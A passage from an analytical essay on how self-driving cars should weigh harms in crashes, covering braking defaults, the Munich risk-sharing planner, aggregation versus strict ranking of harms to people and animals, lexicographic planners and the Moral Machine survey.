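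### Cyclists, wheelchairs and helmets

Under Rule 5, designers should make cars pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. This is compatible with giving everyone the same weight, though it can look like giving vulnerable users extra weight. In the common formula, a cyclist with the same weight as a driver can still get more protection, because the same collision is more severe for someone without a car body around them. Defenders can add that cycling is a fact about the situation. Someone may drive to work, walk to lunch and cycle in the evening, and the severity figure changes with each journey while the person's weight stays at 1.

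Doubling the weight given to every cyclist as well would be a real preference for one group of people. The act does not plainly forbid it, because riding a bicycle is not a personal feature in the way that age is. But how people travel can depend on personal features, since children cannot drive and some people cannot drive because of a disability. A wheelchair is both a means of transport and a sign of someone's physical constitution. A car may keep a greater distance from a wheelchair user in ordinary traffic, but rule 9 seems to forbid using the disability to choose a victim once a crash is unavoidable.

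Helmets raise the opposite problem. A helmet is equipment, not part of a person's physical constitution, so neither rule 9 nor clause (c) clearly stops a planner from choosing to hit the motorcyclist who wears one.

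## No rule for choosing victims: brake, keep to the lane and lower the risk earlier

German law forbids a self-driving car to rank people by personal features but leaves open whether it may swerve into one person to spare several. Some engineers and philosophers think a car doesn't need a rule for that choice. They want the car to brake in its own lane, steer only into empty space, and drive carefully enough beforehand that few emergencies arise.

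### What the trolley story leaves out

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car for a crash differs from the trolley problem in three important ways. Many people decide together in advance how the car should respond, rather than one person deciding at the switch. It also matters who caused the danger in a real crash, but the trolley problem leaves responsibility out. Finally, a car has to act on probabilities, without the certainty about each outcome that the person at the switch has.

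In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that the assumptions of a trolley case are hard to reconcile, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits. He thought ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing, deserve more attention because every car encounters them many times a day.

These objections suggest that dilemmas are rare, but not impossible. The car on Goodall's bridge, for example, can no longer avoid a crash but can still steer. The objection about probabilities is stronger. Hölzer (2025) discusses it in *Enter Technico*, in a review of a book in which the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the lawyer Lando Kirchmair defend trolley cases as a way to isolate one moral question. Hölzer replies that anyone writing rules for real cars must decide how much weight to give a probability and how to compare injuries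 of different severity, and that the idealised cases leave out both.

Hölzer also points out that philosophers have never agreed on why it should be right to turn a trolley but wrong to push someone in front of it. Thomson, who made the puzzle famous, later gave up the view that a bystander may turn the trolley. Hölzer suggests that if no explanation holds up, one option is to stop treating redirection as something a car should do.

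### Braking as the default

Hölzer's own proposal is that the car should brake by default and not take evasive action. The author works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral researcher and speaks only for himself. A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping systems, Regulation No. 157, already comes close to the proposal. By Hölzer's account, it lets a car swerve to avoid a collision only if the manoeuvre:

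- is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking;
- does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path;
- does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake so hard that its driver can't manage it.

The regulation covers cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. Hölzer argues that having someone ready makes no difference in an emergency, because a request to take over moments before a crash is useless.

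Swerving also uses up grip that the car needs for braking. Suppose grip limits the car's combined acceleration from braking and steering to 8 m/s². If steering takes 5 m/s², about 6.2 m/s² remains for braking, and the distance needed to stop from 50 km/h grows from 12.1 to 15.4 metres. Leaving the road is worse, and Hölzer lists the hazards as changing surfaces, loss of control, rollover and collisions with obstacles. The car would have to predict all of these to determine whether swerving reduces harm.

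Official advice to human drivers follows the same reasoning. Several US states tell drivers who are about to hit a deer to brake firmly and stay in the lane, often with the slogan "Don't veer for deer", because a driver who swerves can hit a tree or an oncoming car. In case 5, a car following this advice brakes and hits the horse, which puts its occupants in more danger than turning towards the cat would have. The advice therefore works less well for very large animals.

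The rule gives no answer in the other test cases unless they specify who is in the lane. In case 2, the car brakes and hits whoever is ahead, whether that is the child or the four adults. The rule needs no ages, species or head counts, and it singles nobody out, but it can lead to more deaths than swerving would. If the child and the adults are equally likely to be ahead, an average of 2.5 people die, the same as if the car chose by coin toss.

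Uncertainty about a swerve doesn't by itself justify staying in the lane when that would kill more people. Suppose the four adults are ahead and a successful swerve would hit only the child, but there is a 50% chance that the swerve goes wrong and the car hits all five people. Swerving would then kill three people on average, while staying in the lane would kill four. The chance of failure would have to exceed 75% before staying in the lane saved lives. Hard braking could also make staying in the lane less harmful than swerving, but only if it made each adult's injuries less than a quarter as severe as the child's.

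When staying in the lane would kill many more people than swerving, the case for braking also needs a moral argument. Hölzer argues that such situations will mostly arise because somebody broke the traffic rules, and that it seems wrong to weigh the lives of people who obeyed them against the lives of those who caused the danger. This argument protects a child on the pavement from a car swerving around four jaywalkers. It doesn't apply when all five have obeyed the rules, or when the car is skidding and can't keep to its lane.

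### Ten kilometres an hour

A car that had been travelling more slowly might not have to choose. With steady braking, the distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

with speed in metres per second. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 12.1 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 7.7 metres from 40 km/h. At the point where the slower car has stopped, the faster one is still doing 30 km/h. The difference is so large because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

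| Distance to the person when braking starts | Impact speed from 50 km/h | Impact speed from 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 35 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 8 m | 29 km/h | Stops in time |
| 10 m | 21 km/h | Stops in time |
| 12 m | 3 km/h | Stops in time |

Any delay before the brakes act widens the gap between the two cars' stopping distances. Half a second adds 6.9 metres for the faster car and 5.6 metres for the slower one. With that delay, the faster car is still travelling at about 34 km/h when it reaches the point where the slower one stops.

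Buchanan's article opens with a child running into the road, with a cat on one side and a cliff on the other. If the child is eight metres away when the brakes take effect, a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop in time, but one travelling at 40 km/h can, so the number of points assigned to the cat doesn't matter at the lower speed.

Driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 adds about 18 seconds to every kilometre. Someone has to decide where the lower risk is worth the delay, because the same reasoning supports ever lower speeds, and a car that accepted no risk would never move. Slowing down also does little against dangers that come from elsewhere. Goodall's car is already standing still, boxed in at a traffic light, as a truck approaches from behind.

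### Dividing the risk of an ordinary journey

Keeling, who criticised the Osnabrück experiment, defended trolley cases against their critics in 2020. He argued that the cases stay relevant even if no car ever meets one exactly, because they help to work out which moral reasons apply to messier choices. Goodall had argued in 2016 for moving from trolley problems to managing risk, but that approach raises moral questions too. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the Munich university's institute for AI ethics (IEAI), points out that a car implicitly decides which road user is exposed to more risk when it chooses when to brake and how much distance to keep.

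Even if nobody programs weights for different people's harm into a self-driving car, the way it overtakes a cyclist can imply them. Suppose that moving half a metre towards the middle of the road lowers the cyclist's expected harm by four units and raises an oncoming driver's by two. Moving over implies that harm to the driver counts less than twice as much as the same harm to the cyclist. Not moving over implies that it counts more than twice as much, unless the choice is explained by protecting the car's own occupants or saving time.

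The car could also stay behind the cyclist, which lowers the risk to both people but delays its passengers. Such an option is nearly always available in ordinary traffic but often missing in a crash, which is the best reason to think that managing everyday risk is easier than choosing a victim. Some risk still has to be divided between people, because a car that never overtook anyone would be of little use.

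### Five principles in one planner

The Munich planner is an attempt to divide this everyday risk fairly. Geisslinger and colleagues built it from five principles:

- **Maximum acceptable risk.** This is the limit that sorts the paths before any costs come in.
- **Lowest overall risk.** The planner averages the risk to all road users and prefers a low average. The group calls this the Bayes principle.
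- **Equality.** It compares the road users in pairs and penalises differences between their risks.
- **Priority for the worst-off.** It looks for the worst injury that a path could cause, however unlikely, and tries to make that injury milder. This is the maximin principle, which the group takes from John Rawls's theory of justice.
- **Responsibility.** It gives less consideration to the risk of people who helped to create the danger.

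The other four principles make up the cost of each remaining path:

risk cost = B × average risk + E × inequality + M × (worst harm)^γ − B × responsibility discount

B, E and M are weights on the principles, not on people. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the worst-harm term. Without it, that term would outweigh the other terms because it leaves out the probability of the injury.

The principles can conflict. In the invented example below, a car has three paths past a cyclist and another driver, and its occupants are safe on all three.

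| Path | Cyclist: probability × harm | Driver: probability × harm | Average risk | Inequality | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5% × 0.8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 5% × 0.6 | 10% × 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right | 20% × 0.4 | 20% × 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

The left path has the lowest average risk, the middle path spreads risk most equally, and the right path has the mildest worst injury. With B, E and M equal and γ set to 1, the car goes right because the worst-harm figures are much larger than the others. With γ set to 10, it takes the middle path, so who is at risk depends on an exponent that passengers will never hear of.

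The responsibility discount comes closest to assigning a person a weight. A discount of 0.5 halves how much someone's risk counts towards the average. The discount can apply to road users who break traffic rules or who have more room to avoid the collision, such as a driver approaching another car from behind. Everyone in a motor vehicle also gets a small discount based on the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The group hopes the discount will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop.

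Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. It also can't make an exception for Buchanan's child, because it deliberately ignores age and a child who dashes into the road breaks the same rules as an adult would.

### Who gained in 2,000 simulated scenarios

The group tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. It compared the "ethical" planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The test left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic followed fixed courses regardless of what the car did.

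In that test the principles had equal weights. The group later took the weights from an online survey with 247 usable responses, in which people chose between ways of dividing risk between two strangers. The average weights were 53.5% for the lowest overall risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. Most respondents were men in their twenties, so the sample does not represent all road users. The table shows the total harm from all collisions when the planner ran the scenarios again with these weights, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user.

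| Planner | The car itself | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%, but raised harm to the car's occupants by 6% and to people in other vehicles by about a third.

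Giving priority to the worst-off did badly when it was the only principle, because it took into account only the worst possible injury and not how likely any injury was. The total was 27.91, hardly better than when risk was ignored, and harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose to 5.10.

The totals also support the advice to lower the risk earlier. Switching from the selfish planner to the ethical one reduced total harm by only 2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding a strict limit on acceptable risk to the ethical planner reduced it by a further 21%, to 12.00. In one illustration, the limit made the car wait behind a slow scooter instead of overtaking it in heavy oncoming traffic. An even stricter limit raised the total to 12.73, probably because the simulated traffic would not slow down for a car that was driving too cautiously.

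These results come from deliberately hard scenarios, and real roads would produce far fewer collisions. They suggest that the total depends more on how much risk a car takes than on how it divides that risk, although the division greatly affects cyclists.

### Criticism and later planners

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the Munich planner in a comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, they object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The three paths past the cyclist show that the second objection is right. It is not fatal, because people's moral reasons conflict too, but it means that the path chosen in such cases depends on how the principles are weighted, and Geisslinger and colleagues left those weights to a future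 social consensus. The first objection also has some merit, because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which is very different from choosing a path past a cyclist.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead, in their 2026 study, that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the car's side. They argue that the same collision can hurt one party more than the other, and that one party may be less sure of what the other will do. The objection about injuries seems unfair, since the Munich harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed. The objection about uncertainty is a good one, because a self-driving car overtaking through another driver's blind spot follows a path that its own software has planned but the other driver doesn't know.

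Their own planner therefore estimates how predictable the car is to others. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its movements, and slowed to join behind them when they couldn't. Counting both sides' risk hardly reduced the car's progress. At T-junctions, it covered about 52 metres on average whether it minimised only its own risk or the average of both sides' risk.

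The study also found that the prediction network used by both planners often made physically impossible forecasts and was too confident, especially about the first moments. These errors matter because dividing risk fairly is worth little if the risk estimates are wrong. Tolksdorf and colleagues replaced forecasts that exceeded an acceleration limit with a simpler calculation.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, let a planner learn from trial and error instead of comparing the cost of every path. The software collects rewards for good driving and must keep a separate risk cost, based on the Munich principles, below a limit. It trained on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars and then faced 75 new ones. These were the average risks under the strictest limit:

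| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Counts only the car's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Counts everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Counting other people's risk also made the car safer, presumably because a collision usually hurts both sides. The advantage over counting only the car's own risk is uncertain, since results varied widely between scenarios, and under the loosest limit the version that counted only its own risk was slightly safer for the car. The learned behaviour looks sensible on a two-way road with a cyclist ahead and dense oncoming traffic, where the version with no penalty for risk squeezed past the cyclist and the version that counted everyone's risk stayed behind.

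Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in the risk cost, but their rewards penalize some collisions more than others. The software loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It gains 25 for reaching its destination and loses 15 for leaving the road, so on points alone, leaving the road is as bad as hitting a pedestrian. The risk cost is meant to stop the car from acting on that, but the point values need justifying as much as Buchanan's four points for a cat.

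### What fleet mileage can show

The best evidence for careful driving is Waymo's low rate of serious crashes over more than 220 million driverless miles. The rate suggests that good driving prevents most situations in which a crash-decision rule could matter, but doesn't show how many still occur. A crash report, like the one from Atlanta, describes what the car did but not which other paths it could have taken or whom they would have put at risk.

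Even if none of those 220 million miles included a real choice of victim, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at three in 220 million miles, or one every 73 million. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if every car in the country drove itself, there could be up to 44,000 such choices a year. The real number may be far lower, but too few miles have been driven to show that.

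Waymo's cars also drive only in areas the company has chosen. Hölzer warns against assuming that a car that can drive itself in one environment will do as well in all others. Performance on city streets is weak evidence of how a car would handle a moorland road with loose ponies.

Hölzer adds that a fall in the total number of crashes can hide a shift of harm from people inside cars to people outside them. In the Munich simulation, the selfish planner's total was only 2% higher than the ethical planner's, but it did more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

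## Adding harms up or ranking them

Careful driving makes dangerous choices rarer, but a planner still has to compare harms of different kinds, such as a person's bruise and a dog's death. It can add harms up, so that enough small ones outweigh a large one, or rank them, so that a lower-ranked harm counts only when the higher-ranked ones are equal. Buchanan's species score adds harms up, while the child-first rule and the German ethics commission's rule that people come before animals both rank them.

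### What strict priority changes

As the species score showed, raising a person's value to any finite number only raises the number of animals needed to outweigh that person. Enough animals will always outweigh a person unless each animal's weight is zero, in which case animals do not count at all.

Strict priority still counts harm to animals but compares it last. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) defines the idea for robots. The planner finds the paths that do best on the top-ranked objective, picks from these the ones that do best on the second, and so on. If harm to people ranks above harm to animals, the car in case 1 hits the three cats, and would do the same if there were three thousand. In case 3 no person is at risk, so the car takes the path that does the least harm to animals.

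Most software for finding the best path minimises a single number, so engineers would like to turn the ranking into a score. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues note in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) that this is impossible in general, a result they trace to a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. At every level of risk to people, such a score would need a gap between the number for killing a dog and the number for sparing it. The gaps for different levels could not overlap, because any difference in human risk must outrank the dog. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. That is impossible, because risk is a continuous scale, which has more points than there are fractions.

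A score can give the same rankings as strict priority when outcomes are certain and the numbers involved are small, as the species score with 1,000 points for a human does. This no longer works when outcomes are uncertain.

### Regan's lifeboat

The philosopher Tom Regan gave a moral argument for ranking in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He held that all normal mammals over a year old, including humans, have equal inherent value, meaning value that does not depend on their experiences or usefulness. He then imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can carry only four. All will die unless one goes overboard. Regan thought it should be the dog, because death takes away future opportunities for satisfaction and a person has more of these to lose.

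In a letter to The New York Review of Books in April 1985, Regan extended the verdict to a million dogs. He argued that we should compare harms one individual at a time, and never weigh the harm to an individual against the total for a group. In his view, no single dog loses as much as a person does, so the number of dogs makes no difference.

Unlike Taurek, Regan thought we should harm the few rather than the many when the harms are comparable. When they aren't, his "worse-off principle" protects whoever would lose most, however many others suffer. Abbate, in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*, explains that Regan called two deaths comparable if they take away equal opportunities. This is a problem in case 2, because an eight-year-old has more life ahead than a 40-year-old. On a strict reading, the car should spare the child even if there were forty adults on the other path instead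 of four. Regan could reply that the deaths are close enough to be comparable, but someone would have to decide how close is enough.

Regan's principle ranks harms rather than species. He accepted that it would not be wrong to throw a million people overboard to save one dog, if death would be a smaller loss for each of them than for the dog. A bruise is a smaller loss than death, so his argument does not support letting dogs die to spare people bruises.

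The argument also depends on the dog already being in the same danger as the people. Regan condemned forcing a risk onto an animal that would not otherwise face it. His view would therefore allow a car sliding towards both the adult and the cats in case 1 to steer into the cats. If the cats are sitting safely on the verge, his view seems to forbid steering into them, and few people would accept that. Peter Singer, replying to the letter, borrowed the philosopher Dale Jamieson's objection that nobody should need to ask whether someone fell into the water or was pushed before pulling them out.

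Many critics think the lifeboat verdict contradicts Regan's own theory. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, argues that Regan measures the harm of death only by the satisfactions it prevents. If a dog and a person also have equal inherent value, death destroys that value equally in both, and the fair procedure is to draw straws. Edwards also asks why Regan adds up satisfactions within one life but refuses to add them across several. Edwards would still throw the dog overboard, but on the grounds that inherent worth comes in degrees and a dog has less of it than a person, which is close to Kagan's view.

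*Direct Moral Standing and Regan's Lifeboat Cases*, a University of Calgary thesis, rejects one possible defence of Regan, that dogs' experiences are too alike to add up. It argues that the experiences of different dogs are varied enough to keep adding value, and concludes that Regan's verdict on a million dogs is wrong.

In a 2004 preface, Regan explained a person's greater loss by pointing to the satisfaction of thinking impartially about moral choices, which only rational beings can have. Abbate objects that people differ in how much of this satisfaction they get and in their opportunities for it, so the same measure would rank some people above others. A designer who wants to treat all people equally therefore can't use Regan's reason for putting people first.

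### The case for adding

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, asks whether it could be right to kill one innocent person to spare a vast number of people a minor headache. Most people say no. Norcross argues that anyone who judges acts by their consequences should say yes:

1. Enough mild headaches are worse than one mildly sprained ankle.
2. Enough mildly sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle.
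3. The same holds for worse and worse injuries, up to severe mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death.
4. So enough headaches are worse than one death.

To avoid the conclusion, someone has to reject one of the steps or deny that together they lead to it. The most natural step to reject is the one between death and the next-worst harm, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds hard to believe. Rejecting a step between lesser harms seems even less plausible.

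Norcross's chain is about people, but one more premise extends it to animals. Most people would probably accept a headache to save a dog's life, which suggests that they think the dog's death is worse. If a billion headaches are worse than a person's death, then a billion dead dogs must be worse too. The number of dogs needed to outweigh a person might be far too large to matter in any crash, but strict priority for people implies that no number would be enough.

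Norcross (1998) makes a similar argument from risk in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because that risk would kill five of them on average. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. So one death is better than five million headaches. Defenders of ranking can reply that running a small risk to cure one's own headache is different from making one person die for other people's headaches. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but less so for public decisions such as Norcross's example of raising a speed limit, which saves many drivers a little time and kills a few people.

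Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle view called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A harm counts towards a total only if it is close enough in size to the harm on the other side. Saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden can therefore take priority over saving one life, but sparing people a very minor harm cannot, however many there are. On this view, a dog's death could be too small a loss to count against a person's death but large enough to count against a person's bruise. This probably fits common opinion better than adding up all harms or always putting people first.

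The middle view has a problem when there are more than two paths. Suppose a death has a severity of 1, a broken leg 0.2 and a sprained wrist 0.05. Sprains count against broken legs, and broken legs count against deaths, but sprains do not count against deaths.

| Path | Who is hurt | Total severity |
|---|---|---|
| Left | One pedestrian dies | 1.0 |
| Middle | Six cyclists each break a leg | 1.2 |
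| Right | Thirty bus passengers each sprain a wrist | 1.5 |

Compared two at a time, left beats middle, middle beats right, and right beats left, so no path is best. If the car ignored every harm too small to count against the worst harm on any open path, it would go right. But if a van blocked the left path, which the car was not going to take anyway, the sprains would count again and the car would switch to the middle. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin has argued that views of this kind violate plausible consistency constraints, while Mann defends such views in *The relevance view*. The problem is more serious in a car than in philosophy because a planner repeats its comparison many times a second and could change direction as paths open and close.

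### A likely dead dog or an unlikely injury

Case 4, a 95% chance of killing a dog against a 5% chance of injuring an adult, adapts a question from Sütfeld and colleagues. The species score sends the car towards the adult because it values a person at too few dogs. A car that adds up harms spares the adult only if

weight of a person × severity × 0.05 > weight of a dog × 0.95

The severities in this table are illustrative:

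| Adult's possible injury | Severity | To be spared, a person must count for more than |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 19 dogs |
| Broken leg | 0.2 | 95 dogs |
| Bruise | 0.01 | 1,900 dogs |

If a person counts as much as 500 dogs, a car choosing between an adult and a dog protects the adult from death or a broken leg, but spares the dog when the adult would at worst be bruised. Many people would accept all three results. However, the car also accepts a one-in-500 risk of killing someone to save a dog. The species score, which gives a human 1,000 points, has a similar drawback.

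A wider gap in severity between bruises and deaths reduces that drawback. Suppose a person counts as much as 100,000 dogs and a bruise has a severity of 0.0001. The car still risks the bruise to save the dog, but it no longer accepts a risk of death above about one in 100,000.

A car that gives people strict priority over animals would kill a dog, or even a thousand dogs, to spare one person a one-in-a-million risk of a bruise. Sütfeld told The Christian Science Monitor that a car's system must make reasonable decisions in complex situations, and that categorical rules often don't lead to such decisions.

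The child-first rule has the same flaw, with worse consequences, because it lets adults die to spare a child a tiny risk of a bruise.

### Thresholds, caps and finer rankings

A designer could keep strict priority for people but tell the car to ignore very small risks to them, such as a chance of death below one in 10,000. The car would then spare a dog if that put a person at a 0.9 in 10,000 risk of death, but it would run over a hundred dogs to avoid a risk of 1.1 in 10,000.

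If the threshold applies to each person separately, small risks can add up. When ten bystanders each face a risk of 0.9 in 10,000, the car ignores their combined risk of 9 in 10,000, although it would act on a risk of 1.1 in 10,000 to one person. Applying the threshold to the combined risk solves this within one crash but not across a fleet. Over a million choices at 0.9 in 10,000 each, the cars would save a million dogs and kill about 90 people. That trades one person for about 11,000 dogs, and strict priority was meant to rule out any such trade, though someone might defend the policy because each person's risk is tiny.

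Another fix is to add up harms but cap the total for animals below the value of a person. If a person counts for 20 points and the cap is 19, no number of dogs outweighs a person's certain death. But if each dog counts for two points, ten dogs reach the cap, so killing ten dogs and killing a hundred count the same. The car would also accept almost a 95% chance of killing a person to save ten dogs.

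A gentler version gives the first dog one point and each further dog half as much as the one before. Each added dog raises the total, which approaches two but never reaches it. But the car would accept up to a 5% risk of killing a person to save a single dog, and only about a one in 20,000 risk to save an eleventh dog when ten others are certain to die. It is hard to see why a dog should get less protection because other dogs are dying.

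A designer could also rank harms by severity as well as species: a person's death first, then serious injury to a person, then an animal's death, then a person's bruise. Regan's comparison of individual harms lends some support to this ranking, as does the German act, which gives the highest priority to human life rather than to avoiding every injury. The car in case 4 would then risk the bruise to save the dog. But it would also bruise a busload of passengers to save one dog, and it would kill the dog to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of breaking someone's leg. The designer would also have to draw a line between minor and serious injuries. One dog's death would outweigh an injury just below that line, but no number of dogs' deaths would outweigh a slightly worse injury just above it. Norcross finds this kind of break in the chain implausible.

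A very high but finite weight for people avoids these jumps. Its supporters must accept that enough dogs would outweigh a person, but at a ratio of 100,000 to one, no crash could involve that many dogs.

### Planners that use a strict order

Engineers have nevertheless built planners that use rankings. Li and Okhrin describe one from 2020, by Hong Wang and colleagues, that puts road users in order of priority and reduces the risk of hitting them in that order. Newer planners mostly rank traffic rules rather than road users, but they have the same problem with near-ties.

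*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for situations in which a car cannot obey all its rules at once. In the main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The planner ranks avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, so the car crosses the line, passes the vehicle and returns to its lane.

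They point out that a strict order is too sensitive to tiny differences. Suppose one path costs 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next, while another costs 3.006 and 2. A strict planner takes the path with the cost of 100 because of a difference of 0.001. Halder and colleagues therefore sort costs into bands:

1. The planner replaces each cost with the number of its band, starting at 0 for no violation. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might fall into the same band, and exceeding it by 10 km/h into a higher one.
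2. It compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if the bands are equal.
3. To speed up the search, it combines the bands into a single score. In the example this is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

The progress band goes up to 6 and the lane band up to 3, so together they add at most 27 and can't outweigh a collision. Debreu's result doesn't prevent this, because there are only finitely many bands. But a crash-decision rule would need more collision bands, because the example has just one and so counts a scrape the same as a fatal crash.

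Bands can also reverse the strict order, because when two paths fall into the same band on the top rule, a lower rule decides and may favour the path that is slightly worse on the top rule. Halder and colleagues tested bands on 10,000 random problems and found that using more of them brought the results closer to the exact ranking. A closer match is not always better for crash decisions, because under the exact ranking a car would kill a dog to avoid a negligible risk of a bruise.

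In this scheme, the lowest band contains only costs of exactly zero. If hitting the dog in case 4 posed no risk to people, the car would hit it to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising someone on the other path. On a real road, both paths carry some risk to someone. If the risks are similar, they usually fall in the same band, and the harm to the dog then determines the choice. If a boundary falls between them, a small change in risk can switch the car's choice, as with any threshold.

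Treating small differences as ties, without fixed bands, causes a different problem. Penlington and colleagues did this when comparing test results, with a tolerance of 0.001. As a crash-decision rule, it could go round in circles:

| Path | Expected harm to people | Dogs killed |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 3 |
| Middle | 0.0008 | 2 |
| Right | 0.0016 | 1 |

The middle option beats the left because the difference in human harm is small enough to count as a tie and the middle option kills fewer dogs. The right option beats the middle for the same reason. But the left option beats the right, because the difference in human harm between those two is too large to ignore. Using fixed bands of harm avoids such cycles.

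Penlington and colleagues' planner starts with a weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower-ranked rules. The usual method settles each rule before considering the next and can get stuck with a poor path. The new planner found a better-ranked path than the usual method in 13 of 15 versions of a scene in which another car cuts in before a traffic jam.

The weights become a strict ranking only after infinitely many steps, and a car's planner has to stop much sooner. In the driving tests, the planner stopped after 480 steps, when each rule had only about 2.2 times the weight of the one below it. That is far from strict priority, though the ratio is not an exchange rate between harms, because the rules use different units. A regulator who wanted cars to put people strictly before animals would have to check the weights when the planner stops, as well as the order of the rules.

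## Whether public preferences should set the weights

Whether a planner adds harms up or ranks them, someone has to choose the weights or the order. One proposal is to ask the public, who will share the road with these cars and decide whether to buy them. Researchers have asked millions of people what a car should do in a crash, but the answers depend heavily on the options they are given, and a majority can want something unfair.

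### Forty million choices

In June 2016 researchers opened the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked what it should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

In each session, a visitor made 13 choices between two drawings, clicking on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. One choice was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six factors twice each: species, number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The site also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, for a total of nine factors.

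The researchers then estimated how much each factor mattered, averaged over all the others. For age, the result was

effect of age = probability of sparing the young − probability of sparing the elderly = 0.49

In each choice, one group lived and the other died, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1. The effect of 0.49 is the difference between them, so visitors spared the young in about 74.5% of such choices and the elderly in about 25.5%.

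"The Moral Machine experiment" found that visitors to its website were more likely to spare the young than the old, with a difference in probability of 0.49. This difference measures how often visitors spared each group, and it can't show how many old people they thought one young person should count for. It would be about the same if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the rest tossed a coin, or if every visitor spared the young three times in four. The values from the virtual-reality experiment with dogs and goats had the same limitation.

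The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people crossing legally and people of high status. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, the physically fit and pedestrians, and for letting the car stay on course.

Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A baby in a pram, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman ranked highest. The probability of sparing the girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing the adult. The dog ranked near the bottom, followed by a criminal and then the cat. Buchanan's score ranks the cat above the dog.

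These results settle few of the five test cases. In case 3, the five dogs outnumber the two cats and belong to the preferred species, so most visitors would presumably spare the dogs. In case 2, a strong preference for saving more lives conflicts with a preference for saving children, and average effects do not show which is stronger when four adults are at risk. Case 4 depends on probabilities, but every death in the Moral Machine was certain. Case 5 involves a horse, but the only animals in the Moral Machine were dogs and cats.

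### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

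Germany is in the Western cluster and France is in the Southern one, so a car that used local preferences would have to change its weights at the border. A worldwide average would avoid this, but it would give the most influence to the countries where the website was popular. The 130 countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each.

The visitors were also volunteers. Awad and colleagues describe them as arguably similar to the internet-connected people who are likely to use driverless cars early, and warn policymakers not to treat the data as settling what society wants. Few early users are likely to be 80, so although they are a sensible group to ask about buying a car, they are less suitable for deciding how much risk an 80-year-old pedestrian should bear.

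### An option to treat people equally

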